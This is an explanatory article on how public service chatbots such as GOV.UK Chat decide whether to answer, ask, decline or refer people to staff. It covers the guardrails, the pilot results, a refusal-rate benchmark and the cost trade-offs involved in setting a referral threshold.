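# Human oversight and referral to staff in public service chatbots

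## What public service chatbots do and where staff come in

Public service chatbots answer typed questions about tax, benefits, health or local services on behalf of a government body or a publicly funded advice service. In autumn 2026, a pensioner in England might ask one whether she has to pay back her Winter Fuel Payment, a yearly sum towards heating costs. For many people the answer is short. Under the official guidance, *Winter Fuel Payment*, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, takes the money back from anyone whose total income is over £35,000, not counting a partner's income. HMRC usually does this by changing the person's tax code, which adds about £17 a month in tax for a typical payment of £200, according to its notice *Pensioners urged to be alert to Winter Fuel Payment scams*. In the same notice, HMRC points people to an online checking tool and adds that "there's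 no need to call us".

The same question can be harder to answer when someone else asks it. A pensioner who files a Self Assessment return, which self-employed people and some others complete each year, must enter the payment there and repay it through the tax bill. If she reports through Making Tax Digital for Income Tax, HMRC's newer scheme for filing with commercial software, she cannot repay through the software and should wait for a letter. Someone whose 2025 payment HMRC is still recovering in January 2027 will have two deductions at once, about £30 to £33 a month. An executor asking about a parent who has died usually repays the money while settling the estate.

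People near the £35,000 threshold can also get their own income wrong. Dividends, trust income and the state pension all count towards it, according to MoneyWeek's *HMRC to start clawing back Winter Fuel Payments from certain pensioners*. *Unexpected tax code change?*, by the accountancy firm Azets, explains that pension contributions and Gift Aid donations (gifts to charity that carry tax relief) do not reduce the figure, although they do for the £100,000 threshold above which the tax-free allowance shrinks. A pensioner who knows the rule for one threshold could easily apply it to the other.

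Almost none of this is clear from the question "do I have to pay it back?". Whether a case is routine depends on facts about the person, and people leave them out because they do not know which ones matter. If a chatbot gives an executor the £35,000 rule, the answer is correct but does not help the executor settle the estate.

### Two kinds of chatbot

Older chatbots give answers that staff wrote in advance. Developers list the purposes people come with, called intents, and collect sample phrasings for each. A classifier then matches each new message to the nearest intent. If the match is close enough, the chatbot shows the prepared answer. Otherwise, it typically asks the person to reword the message or shows a menu. Frida, the chatbot of the Norwegian welfare agency NAV, was developed using this design. A major advantage of the design is that officials have written every word the public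 reads. However, the chatbot can still pick the wrong answer, and it can help executors, for example, only if someone anticipated their needs.

Newer systems use a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate new text, to write a new answer each time. A model that relies only on its training text may reproduce repealed rules or another country's law. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches passages from a chosen set of documents and the model writes its answer from them.

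Portugal's government opened a chatbot of this kind on its gov.pt portal in January 2025, covering more than 2,300 public services. Little technical information about it is public, but Branco, Gomes and colleagues built an alternative using the same web pages and described how it works in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026). Their software splits the pages into paragraphs in advance and turns each paragraph into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. It converts each incoming question the same way and finds up to ten of the closest titles. The language model receives the question with those titles and judges whether it falls within the portal's subject matter. If it does, the system fetches up to three documents, giving equal weight to shared words and similarity of meaning, and the model writes an answer from them.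 Otherwise, the model tells the person that the question is outside the portal's subject matter and suggests a rewording.

No step in that sequence involves staff. The check compares a question with titles, so it tests the question's subject but not its difficulty, and an executor's question about a heating payment would pass as easily as anyone else's. For their test, Branco and colleagues wrote 125 direct questions with answers on the site, 12 that were plainly out of scope (a football result, a recipe for cod) and 9 that only seemed to be in scope, such as how to book a vet through the national health service. They then added a more verbose version of each. They had no category for questions that are in scope but still need an official.

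Staff can also use either kind of technology themselves, so that only they see its output. For example, Caddy drafts replies for advisers at the UK charity network Citizens Advice. The attraction is speed. *Phone waiting times for public services could be cut in half* (2025), Newsio's repost of a Sky News report, credits an AI trial at four Citizens Advice teams with cutting the average call from eight minutes to four. That figure doesn't show whether callers got better or worse answers. For oversight, who reads the output first matters more than speed. An adviser reading a draft can ask the caller "is this about your own payment?" before the draft does any harm. When a chatbot talks to the public directly, the first reader is the person with the problem, who is usually the least able to notice that the answer leaves out a condition.

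### Information, advice and decisions

Giving information means stating a rule the same way to everyone, for example that HMRC recovers the payment from people with incomes over £35,000. Advice applies the rule to one person and recommends an action, such as opting out of the next payment before the September deadline. A decision changes the person's legal or financial position, as when HMRC alters their tax code.

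Governments generally present their chatbots as sources of information. *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), the Government Digital Service's announcement of the British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, says that it "does not attempt to provide advice". The official transparency record, *GOV.UK Chat*, from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), adds that the tool neither makes decisions nor assists with them. In the United States, the Trump administration launched America.gov on 29 September 2026. It draws on roughly 29,000 government websites and for now answers questions and directs people to services, according to FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together*. Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* reports that the plan for next year includes letting people use it to apply for a passport and enrol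 in Medicare, the public health insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. Submitting an application is not the same as deciding it, but a mistake in an application is harder to undo than a mistake in guidance.

It is hard to keep information separate from advice in conversation. The tax expert Dan Neidle asked GOV.UK Chat whether a £1,000 rise from a salary of £99,000 would affect his eligibility for tax-free childcare. LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that the chatbot told him he would remain eligible because the scheme "does not have an upper income limit". The scheme does have a limit, of £100,000. Neidle complained that the chatbot "gives the impression it provides advice", and this example supports him, because he supplied a salary and a pay rise and got back a conclusion about himself. A disclaimer may limit the government's responsibility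 for the answer, but a parent deciding whether to take the pay rise will still use it as advice.

### Where a human can stand

Officials who promise "human oversight" may mean any of four positions for staff, and the problems staff can catch depend heavily on the position.

Staff are first involved before launch, when officials set the chatbot's scope by choosing which documents it may use and which subjects it must avoid. They can change these limits later. Business Today's *Trump launches redesigned America.gov with AI chatbot* reports that on the day America.gov opened, its chatbot began refusing what it labelled "political questions" after some of its early answers had not matched the president's public statements. Limiting scope takes little effort and applies to every conversation, but it sorts questions only by subject, so it can't separate the easy version of the heating question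 from the hard one.

Another option is prior approval, in which staff must accept or edit what the AI has written before anyone uses it. Only this arrangement lets staff stop a wrong answer before it reaches someone, provided the reviewer notices the error. It also takes staff time on every question, and most services bought a chatbot to save that time.

Elsewhere, staff see only the cases that the chatbot passes on. This lets them give difficult cases the attention they need. But if the chatbot never refers the executor's question, even the most experienced adviser can't help.

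Monitoring is the last stage, when staff check answers the chatbot has already given, using samples, automated flags or complaints. This can improve the service for later users, but it usually comes too late for someone who has already acted on a bad answer, unless the service can identify and contact them.

In the record for GOV.UK Chat, DSIT's entry on human review unusually names the user rather than an official. The tool encourages users to check the linked pages, which is sensible advice but weak oversight, because it relies on the person who had to ask in the first place.

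### Referral and its two errors

A chatbot makes a referral when it directs a person to a qualified member of staff or an outside professional instead of settling the matter itself. A referral can be a handover or signposting. In a handover, staff take over the same conversation with its history, so an executor, for example, does not have to explain the death again. Signposting gives only a link, a telephone number or the name of a service, and the person must make contact and start from the beginning. GOV.UK Chat does not currently offer handovers. Some people in its pilots wanted an adviser who could see their records, and the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a transfer to departmental staff as longer-term work.

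A chatbot can avoid giving bad advice by refusing to answer, but a refusal alone does not refer the person to anyone who can help. In *Government launches AI chatbot*, a writer for the consumer organisation Which? describes asking GOV.UK Chat how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. The chatbot replied that it could not give advice and later told her to rephrase. If it had named a kind of professional to consult, that would have been signposting.

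A missed referral is a case that needed staff but stayed with the chatbot, like that of the executor who got the £35,000 rule. A needless referral is a case sent to staff that the chatbot could have settled correctly, such as that of a pensioner on £20,000 who waits on the telephone to hear that she owes nothing. Referring cases more readily usually reduces missed referrals but increases needless ones.

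Missed referrals are harder to detect than needless ones. Staff receive the needless referrals, so they can count them and complain about them. After a missed referral, the person closes the window, and the conversation may look like a success in the service's statistics. Accuracy scores do not solve this problem, because an answer can match the guidance fully and still go to someone whose case the guidance does not settle. Published evidence on public service chatbots is mostly about accuracy, and evidence on missed referrals is scarce.

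### Why governments automate

Telephone advice is expensive and there is not enough of it. In 2022–23, HMRC spent £881 million on customer service and received 38 million calls. It ended the year with the equivalent of 21,282 full-time customer service staff. The National Audit Office's *HMRC customer service* (2024) describes HMRC's response as a "digital-first" approach, which reserves advisers for complex queries and people who need extra support. Saving money is a large part of the reason. The National Audit Office's *Taxpayers let down by poor HMRC customer service* reports that the Treasury had asked for annual savings of £75 million in customer services by 2024–25, and that HMRC later raised the target to £149 million.

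DSIT made a similar case for GOV.UK Chat. In its May 2026 press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, the department said that some government call centres receive around 100,000 calls a day and cited research suggesting that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions. Staff would then have more time for complex cases, and helplines would remain for those who need them. Singaporean officials gave a similar assurance about the chatbot their government began testing in 2026, telling CNA that it does not replace helplines or officers (*Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible*, 2026).

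The figure of 100,000 calls a day is HMRC's own volume, as given in the government's *State of digital government review*. It may count attempted calls rather than answered ones, since the National Audit Office estimated that people attempted 36.5 million calls in 2023–24, or 100,000 a day, and advisers answered only 16 million of them.

The "up to half" figure is harder to assess, because the department did not name the research. For HMRC it looks optimistic. The tax authority estimated that 72% of its calls in 2023–24 came from "failure demand", which includes its own mistakes and delays, customers chasing progress and customers' errors. To settle half of all calls, a chatbot would have to handle all of the remaining 28% and nearly a third of the failure demand. General guidance might clear up some customers' errors, but it cannot tell a caller why a refund is late, and at least 13% of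 calls are from people chasing progress, according to *Taxpayers let down by poor HMRC service, says NAO*, from the chartered accountants' institute ICAEW. The department was writing about callers in general, so its figure could still hold elsewhere.

The existing telephone service has its own problems. ICAEW notes that in exit surveys, taxpayers said 29% of the calls HMRC handled had not satisfactorily resolved their query. A chatbot that answers easy questions correctly would be a real gain, especially at night. But the weak telephone service also makes referrals less useful, because sending people to a helpline where fewer than half of attempted calls reach an adviser does not in itself solve their problem.

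Designing a commercial chatbot involves many of the same choices, but a shopper who finds a retailer's chatbot useless can buy from someone else, while a taxpayer has only one tax authority and a claimant only one benefits agency. The executive order behind America.gov goes further by making the site the "single point of entry" for the online services it covers.

The person who asked also bears the consequences of an error. Which? warns that someone who relies on a wrong answer from GOV.UK Chat still owes the tax and may also owe a penalty, and the chatbot's mistake is unlikely to overturn a fine because users are repeatedly reminded to check official guidance. A tax bill eventually brings the error to light, but a person who is wrongly told that she has no right to a benefit may never claim it, and she won't receive a letter correcting the mistake.

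## How a chatbot chooses to answer, ask, decline or refer

A chatbot can respond to a message in four ways: answer it, ask the person for more information, decline, or refer the person to someone else. Without added rules or checks, a language model nearly always answers. A rule or check must trigger the other three responses, and each rule needs some signal as input.

### Signals that can trigger a referral

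A chatbot can recognise a request for a person from phrases such as "speak to an adviser", but people are often less direct. In the comments under Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), a blog post about plans for GOV.UK Chat, someone wrote "Need advisor for my tax return". That could mean an HMRC adviser, an accountant or help with the form. In their next comment, the same person asked for an HMRC adviser to reset an access code, so the immediate problem was getting into an account. Government staff replied with a link to HMRC's contact page.

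A chatbot that correctly recognises that a request needs a person can transfer it only when staff are available. The web chat for GOV.UK One Login, the government's sign-in system, runs around the clock. However, it can transfer complex issues to a live agent only from 8 am to 8 pm on weekdays, according to Government Digital Service's *Ringing in success with the GOV.UK One Login contact centre* (2024).

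Officials can also list topics that always go to staff, such as a death or suspected fraud. The software checks each message for these topics, using keywords or a classifier. A list is easy to inspect and change, but it misses people who never name the topic. An executor may ask about "Dad's heating payment" without mentioning that he has died. The list would also send staff routine questions, such as how to order a death certificate.

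Requests for personal advice are harder to spot. A classifier can learn to recognise the wording of "Should I opt out of the payment?" as a request for a recommendation. The answer to "Do I have to pay it back?" depends just as much on who is asking, but it is worded like a question of fact.

A text chatbot also has to detect distress from the person's words alone, because it can't hear their voice or see their face. The system may look for mentions of suicide, violence or having no food, or use a model to judge the whole message. It will miss the distress of someone who writes calmly about a late payment and doesn't mention that she can't feed her children. An angry figure of speech can also set off a false alarm.

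Other signals come from inside the system. In retrieval-augmented generation, the search step scores how closely each passage matches the question. If even the best score is low, the documents may not cover the question, and the chatbot can decline or refer. But unusual wording can also produce a low score when the right page exists. A high score means only that the passage and the question are about the same thing. The page on Winter Fuel Payment would closely match an executor's question about the payment even if it didn't answer it.

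Developers can estimate a model's confidence by looking at the probabilities it gave to the words it produced, asking it to rate its own certainty, or putting the same question to it repeatedly and checking whether the answers agree. These estimates help only if the model is well calibrated, which means that its confidence matches how often it is right. Among answers with 90% confidence, about nine in ten should be correct. Good calibration on questions about a rule does not ensure that the model can judge whether the rule settles a particular case. A model can correctly give high confidence to an income threshold of £35,000 without any information about whether the pensioner asking has a second income.

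A chatbot can identify repeated failure only over several messages. It can count the questions it could not match, or the times a person rephrased the same request, and offer a member of staff after the second or third attempt. This suits older chatbots, which can detect when they have no matching answer. A newer one can give a fluent wrong answer that is never counted. Some people also leave before the count gets high enough. Eastern Eye's *What happens when your bank or energy company puts an AI chatbot* reports a Citizens Advice survey of people who had to deal with essential services, such as banking and energy, without access to a human adviser. Of those surveyed, 14% gave up altogether.

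### A message's path through GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat uses some of these signals, and one question shows where it uses them. In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British organisation that explains tax to people on low incomes, told the chatbot about a pension of £33,000 and asked, "do I need to give you back my heating payment?" LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) includes the question and the reply.

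The system first checks each message for personal data. DSIT's transparency record, published in October 2025 for the version then in testing, describes simple pattern matching for email addresses, telephone numbers and card numbers. If the system finds one, it rejects the message and tells the user. A message that mentions a pension of £33,000 would pass, and Which? notes that people can include details such as salary. The answer depends on income, but the chatbot also asks people not to share personal information, and a cautious user could easily think this includes the facts needed for an answer.

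Another check, the input guardrail, looks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to manipulate the chatbot. According to the developer page *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, updated in April 2026, a language model reads the user's question and returns a pass or a fail. The Government Digital Service counted 508 jailbreak attempts in its two pilots and said the guardrails stopped them all. This check doesn't assess whether a question is difficult, so the heating question would pass again.

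The question router uses a language model to classify each message by what the user seems to want and choose from a fixed set of response strategies, according to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Its categories include greetings, requests for advice and genuine questions that GOV.UK content can answer. The team built the router partly to give people "a constructive way forward" when the chatbot can't do what they ask. For the heating question, the response depends on whether the router classifies "do I need to" as a request for a rule or for advice.

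If the router classifies the message as a genuine question, the system searches the guidance. In October 2025, the search covered about 100,000 pages, split into roughly 700,000 passages. The system matches passages to the question by meaning, as the Portuguese alternative does, then reorders the results to favour current pages and suitable document types. The model receives the selected passages with their headings, along with instructions to answer only from them and cite its sources.

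A second guardrail, which is another call to a language model, then checks the finished answer. It returns either an all-clear or the numbers of the rules that the answer broke. The full rules are private, but *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* gives personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric as examples. According to the transparency record, the guardrail also looks for any advice in the response, which gives the service a second chance to catch a personal recommendation that the router let through.

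The team added this check in 2024, after testers trying to provoke bad answers exposed problems that the team did not think better instructions would fix. According to its decision record, *Output guardrails* (2024), the team put all the rules into a single model call, which was faster and cheaper than a separate call for each and could be ready in time for the pilot. It acknowledged that a complicated set of instructions might fail and was concerned that false alarms would block good answers. Because the pilot was closed, it accepted that some inappropriate messages would get through. That version used OpenAI's GPT-4o, whereas the current one uses Anthropic's Claude models.

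Both guardrails can stop a conversation from going wrong, but when a message is blocked, the person sees a refusal and the message does not go to an official. The published accounts of GOV.UK Chat clearly describe two of the signals covered earlier, requests for advice and gaps in the guidance. The transparency record also mentions an assessment of whether the system is likely to be able to answer, but does not explain how it works. The engineering account does not describe a count of failed attempts or a separate response to a request for a person.

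### Clarifying questions and partial answers

GOV.UK Chat has two options besides answering in full or refusing, one of which is to ask the user a question. During the first pilot, some people worded questions in ways that the chatbot could not answer with confidence, and some of them got no answer. The Government Digital Service then enabled it to ask for clarification when a question is ambiguous.

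A chatbot may need to ask for more information even when the person's question is clear. A check for ambiguity could catch "How do I cancel it?", where "it" is undefined, but miss the heating question, which is clear but leaves out a fact the answer depends on. An experienced adviser would ask "do you have any other income?" because she knows the rule and can see which fact is missing. To do the same, a chatbot would have to find the conditions in the guidance and compare them with what the person has said before it writes an answer.

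Government Digital Service's *'Active listening' for chat interfaces* makes the case for asking before answering. After examining 200 real question-answer pairs, the team identified at least eight ways in which a chatbot could help more by working out what the person needed before replying. It found that a chatbot that answers at once can misread the need, add redundant information and lead people to dead ends. But asking takes longer, since each question adds a turn, and an answer already took 10.7 seconds on average in testing.

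The chatbot uses earlier messages to interpret new ones, so they can supply some of the missing facts, but they can also mislead it. The official guidance *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) recommends clearing the conversation before asking about something new, to make answers more accurate. Someone who asks about her own heating payment and then about her late mother's has good reason to do this, though she may well think she is still on the same subject.

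When GOV.UK has no complete answer, the chatbot's other option is to give a partial one and direct the user to the most relevant guidance available. The Government Digital Service considers it better to give a partial answer that states its limits, or no answer, than to mislead someone. This approach is sensible when the published guidance is incomplete, because the search may reveal the gap. But if the user has left out relevant details, the chatbot may find the rule stated in full, with nothing to indicate that its answer is partial.

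### What the pilots measured

The Government Digital Service ran two public pilots. For the first, it recruited 10,136 people, who asked 23,838 questions on a web version. The second gave 641 people access to a test version of the GOV.UK app, where they asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. The second pilot used Apple's system for trial apps, so Android users could not take part.

In the web study, staff ran 99 remote usability tests with five timed tasks each, had 15 people keep diaries for a week, and scored 1,084 question-answer pairs from 419 conversations. In the app study, they reviewed answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope. The department's two satisfaction figures are based on less data. It reports that 73% of app users in a follow-up survey found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. The app study lists 45 survey responses, and if they come from the same survey,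 the percentages correspond to 33 and 29 people.

The main result is a rise in accuracy from 76% to 90% across all topics. The team calls the 76% its "earliest benchmark" and does not tie it to either pilot, so the rise does not compare the web and app versions. The underlying models improved in the meantime, and the team changed the search and the instructions, so the figures don't isolate the effect of any one change.

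Experts and automated tools scored the answers and counted one as accurate only if it met all the standards for published content. This is a stricter test than checking for false statements, and many of the failures were answers that dealt with only part of the question. But it gives every failure the same weight, whether the answer left out a minor detail or a condition that someone would lose money by not knowing. An average across all topics can also hide low accuracy on one of them.

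The other main figure is an answer rate of 88% for questions within scope. It excludes questions outside the published guidance, including those about a person's own records, which often need staff. The Government Digital Service does not say whether a clarifying question or a partial answer counts as an answer. If either does, the share of people who got everything they asked for is lower than 88%.

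If the 90% applies to the in-scope questions that the chatbot answered, then of every 100 in-scope questions, 12 would get no answer, about 79 an accurate answer and about 9 an inaccurate one. Any of these groups could include missed referrals. The executor who gets a correct statement of the £35,000 rule is among the 79, and someone who needs an official but gets a refusal with no contact details is among the 12.

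To count missed referrals, officials would have to read a sample of conversations, decide which people needed staff, and check whether the chatbot referred them. In some cases they would also have to contact the person, because the fact that made staff necessary may never have come up in the conversation. The reviewers of those 419 web conversations had some of the material needed for this, but the published findings don't include a count of missed referrals.

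### The launch and the missing handover

GOV.UK Chat could not hand users over to departmental staff when the Government Digital Service reported on the pilots in March 2026. The chatbot became available to the app's users on 26 March, without publicity, and officially launched on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, and the Service said the chatbot was performing at the same level as in the recent pilot but gave no new figures.

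The launch announcement still described help with contacting departments as something to explore, and the department does not appear to have announced a working handover since. Its plans also leave open where users would be sent. The December 2025 blog post describes transfers to departmental customer support but also mentions passing users to a department's own AI agent. A second chatbot might give a better answer, but transferring a user to it would count as a referral only if it could bring in staff.

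For now, users mostly get a link to guidance, which LITRG calls signposting. The link helps them check an answer, but it doesn't put them in touch with anyone who can help if the guidance doesn't settle their problem.

### Definite answers to incomplete questions

The chatbot's reply to LITRG's heating question began, "No, you do not need to give back your winter fuel payment." This is right if the pension is the person's only income. But the £35,000 threshold applies to total income, so a little over £2,000 from savings, dividends or a part-time job would make the answer wrong. The reply then suggested checking whether income was over the threshold and linked to the correct page. LITRG was concerned that people would stop reading after the first line, which is reasonable because that line answers their question.

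The reply therefore included the condition, but in the wrong place. The chatbot would have prevented the misunderstanding if it had asked about other income first, or begun with "only if your total income is £35,000 or less".

LITRG also asked whether capital gains tax, the tax on the profit from disposing of an asset, would be due if someone gave a house to their sister. The chatbot said no tax would be due. But tax law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so the giver may owe tax without having received any money. That depends on facts missing from the question, such as how much the house has gained in value and whether it was the giver's main home. This error was worse than the one in the heating answer because the chatbot also left out the rule that makes those facts relevant, so a reader would not have known there was anything to check.

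Both replies opened with a definite conclusion and no sign of doubt. The wording doesn't show how confident the model was by any internal measure, so it is impossible to say whether a confidence trigger would have fired. But such a trigger could easily have missed both cases, because a model that fails to detect a missing fact is unlikely to register low confidence. The filter for advice did not help either. If the live version works as the transparency record describes, users see only answers that have passed the output guardrail, so the guardrail must have let through two conclusions about what a particular person owed.

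The tax expert Dan Neidle found the opposite fault, where the chatbot hedged on a question that has a plain answer. LBC reports that he asked whether he would have to declare and pay tax on two MacBooks sold on eBay for £1,300. The chatbot said it would depend on whether the profit was subject to capital gains tax. Neidle called this "stupid", because the tax does not apply to a MacBook. A service that referred users to an adviser whenever the chatbot hedged would refer the laptop seller but not the person giving away a house.

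The chatbot gave at least one good answer in the LITRG test. When asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filing a tax return, it correctly gave the £10,000 registration threshold for savings income and added that other factors could still require a return. LITRG found the response comprehensive. That question also left out facts about the person, so the chatbot can deal with incomplete questions, but not reliably.

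LITRG concluded that accuracy on tax was lower than the government's 90% figure, but acknowledged that its own sample was much smaller and covered only tax. It does not give the number of questions or a score. The test shows that these errors happen and how, but not how often. *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (Tax Adviser, 2026), LITRG's summary for tax professionals, suggests that the chatbot may have trouble with tax because it uses general GOV.UK guidance and not HMRC's manuals, which set out the department's detailed interpretation of the law.

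### How rarely language models decline

A larger test examined language models without a government service built around them. For *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) created 22,066 question-and-answer pairs from 2,781 GOV.UK pages. A language model wrote both the questions and the reference answers, using posts from public forums as a guide to how people phrase things. The researchers put the first third of the questions to seven models, and a sample of 500 to four OpenAI models that were harder to access. Two of the models, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, came out in December 2025, so they were tested within weeks of the paper's date, 5 February 2026.

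The researchers tested each model twice, once with basic instructions and once with three sample exchanges. A small classifier looked for replies in which the model declined to answer. For the rest, another model split each reply into separate claims and checked them against the facts in the reference answer. The score combines precision, the share of the reply's claims that the reference supports, with recall, the number of supported claims divided by the number of reference facts, up to a maximum of 1. It is the harmonic mean of the two:

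score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For example, if the reference has 10 facts and a reply contains 20 claims, of which 10 are supported, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and the score is about 0.67. Scores in the table are from the test with basic instructions.

| Model | Declined, basic instructions | Declined, three examples | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.38% | 1.52% | 0.87 | 0.92 |
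| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.80% | 0.82% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.22% | 0.48% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 1.37% | 1.52% | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.71% | 1.58% | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.16% | 0.68% | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.40% | 0.00% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.60% | 0.80% | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.20% | 0.00% | 0.81 | 0.96 |
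| ChatGPT o3 | 0.20% | 0.60% | 0.81 | 0.96 |

No model declined more than 1.58% of questions. The true rates may be lower, because the classifier wrongly marked about one valid answer in 150 as a refusal. With basic instructions, only Kimi K2 Instruct had a refusal rate high enough for Majithia and colleagues to distinguish from that error.

The benchmark doesn't directly test whether the models answered when they should have declined. Every question came from a GOV.UK page that answers it, so a perfect model would have declined none of them. The scores give better evidence of this problem, because each model's mean is well below its median, which means that a minority of replies scored very badly while most did well. The models answered almost all of the questions with very low scores, and for some of these, declining or sending the person elsewhere would probably have been safer.

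The scores need some caution. The checker was a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and it could mark a true claim as unsupported if the reference answer left it out. It may also have scored long replies too highly. Claude 4.5 Haiku made almost 17 more claims per reply than the reference answers contained, yet it had the highest mean score. However, the checker's results agreed closely with human judgement on a set of 100 outputs.

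The benchmark's main limitation for studying referral is that it counts a reply recommending an expert as an answer, so its refusal figures do not show how often models referred people. The researchers also adjusted the instructions for writing reference answers so that the answers would not defer unnecessarily to other authorities. That makes sense in a test of factual knowledge, but it means the benchmark gives no credit for recognising that someone needs an adviser.

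The results also do not transfer directly to GOV.UK Chat. They come from general models relying on what they had learned in training, whereas GOV.UK Chat adds a search of official pages, a router and guardrails. Newer models have since replaced several of those in the table and may behave differently. Still, the results suggest that a service can't count on the underlying model to decline on its own.

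The Open Data Institute, the London research body that led the work, published some of the errors. Qwen3-32B gave a small charity the standard Self Assessment deadline without asking about its legal form, which determines which return it must file and when. The right response was a question, as it was for the pensioner with £33,000. But a reply that only asked for the charity's legal form would have earned no marks, because it contained none of the facts in the reference answer.

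## Where to set the referral threshold

Suppose a chatbot estimates that its answer to a pensioner has a one in ten chance of being wrong. Whether it should answer or refer her to staff depends on how much harm a mistake would do, how burdensome the referral would be, and how often staff get the same kind of question wrong.

### Weighing an error against a referral

Let p be the chance that the chatbot's answer is wrong, and q the chance that a member of staff's answer is wrong. Let L be the loss from an error and c the cost of a referral, including staff time and the person's wait. If the chatbot answers, the expected cost is p × L. If it refers, the expected cost is q × L + c, because staff make mistakes too. Referral is cheaper when p × L is greater than q × L + c. Dividing by L gives the rule:

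refer when p > q + c/L

Suppose staff are wrong 5% of the time (q = 0.05) and a referral costs £6. If an error would cost the person £60, the threshold is 0.05 + 6/60, or 0.15. If it would cost £3,000, the threshold is 0.05 + 6/3,000, or about 0.052. A chatbot with a 10% chance of error should answer in the first case, because the expected cost is £6 if it answers and £9 if it refers. In the second case it should refer, because the expected cost is £300 if it answers and £156 if it refers.

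The threshold should therefore vary by topic. If it were 0.15 for every topic, the chatbot would answer questions with £3,000 at stake that it gets wrong 14% of the time. Lowering it to 0.052 for every topic would send staff questions with only £60 at stake, which cost more to refer than to answer. LITRG's test of GOV.UK Chat included two questions that should have different thresholds, one about a heating payment typically worth £200 and one about the gift of a house, where the tax could run to many thousands of pounds.

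The threshold never falls below q, the staff error rate, however large the loss. Where staff err as often as the chatbot, a referral adds a wait without reducing errors. This matters most for obscure rules, which are hard for everyone. If staff are wrong 12% of the time on an obscure area of trust taxation, the chatbot with a 10% error rate should answer even the £3,000 question itself.

With signposting, q also has to cover people who never get through. If one in five gives up and bears the full loss, and staff are wrong 5% of the time for the rest, q becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.24. On these figures, the rule would leave a £3,000 question with a chatbot that is wrong 20% of the time. The arithmetic is right, but it makes more sense to fix the helpline than to leave such questions with the chatbot.

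The rule also doesn't specify whose losses and expenses to count. The person bears most of L, while the department pays for the staff time in c. A department that considered only its own budget would set L close to zero when a person might be wrongly discouraged from claiming a benefit, so it would almost never refer such a case to staff.

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this reasoning to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rules for trading errors against the cost of rejecting a case. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove a version for language models in which the human never errs, so the threshold is c/L. They also prove that a constant bias in the estimate of p raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it further. For example, a chatbot that has a threshold of 0.15 and underestimates its error probability by five percentage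 points refers a case only when the true probability is above 0.20.

### What a limit on referrals does

The cost rule applies to one question at a time, but a service manager has to handle many. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 questions, of which 800 need staff (these figures are also invented). Sensitivity is the share of those 800 that the chatbot refers, and specificity is the share of the other 9,200 that it does not refer. Raising the threshold lowers sensitivity and raises specificity.

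| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% |
| Specificity | 90% | 94% |
| Correct referrals | 680 | 600 |
| Missed referrals | 120 | 200 |
| Needless referrals | 920 | 552 |
| All referrals | 1,600 | 1,152 |

If staff can take only 1,200 referrals, the service has to use the higher threshold, and 80 more people who needed staff stay with the chatbot than with the lower one.

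A manager could easily miss this, because the usual statistics improve. If every referral reaches staff, the containment rate rises from 84% to 88%. The share of referrals that needed staff rises from 43% to 52%, so staff will probably feel that the chatbot is choosing cases better. The service makes 448 fewer referrals, which at £6 each saves £2,688, or about £34 for each extra missed case. Ignoring staff errors, the change is worthwhile only if a missed case costs less than £34.

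No public service appears to have published the numbers needed to fill in this table for its chatbot. Some commercial figures look much better than the invented ones. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports precision and recall above 90% for handovers by a triage agent, which its developers tested themselves. Recall is another name for sensitivity, and precision is the share of referrals that needed staff. If both were exactly 90%, the agent would miss 80 of the 800 cases that need staff and refer only 80 others needlessly.

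Precision depends on how often conversations need staff. A system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a precision of 90% when half the conversations need staff, and of 44% when 8% do. Developers who fill a test with difficult cases will therefore measure a higher precision than the system will have in ordinary use. Precision is lower still for emergencies, which make up far less than 8% of conversations.

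### Selective prediction and the risk-coverage curve

Selective prediction is the general theory of systems that answer some questions and decline the rest. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines such a system as a pair of functions. One produces an answer, and the other, the selector, determines whether the system gives it, usually by comparing an uncertainty score with a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, much like a chatbot's answer rate. Selective risk is the average loss on those answers, which equals the error rate if every error counts the same.

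To draw a risk-coverage curve, developers take questions with known answers, vary the threshold across its whole range, and plot the error rate against coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also reports the error rate at 80% and 90% coverage, and the area under the curve, where lower is better. If GOV.UK Chat's reported 88% answer rate and 90% accuracy describe the same questions, they give one point on its curve. Officials choosing a threshold would want the rest of the curve to see, for example, whether answering 75% of questions would halve the errors or barely change them.

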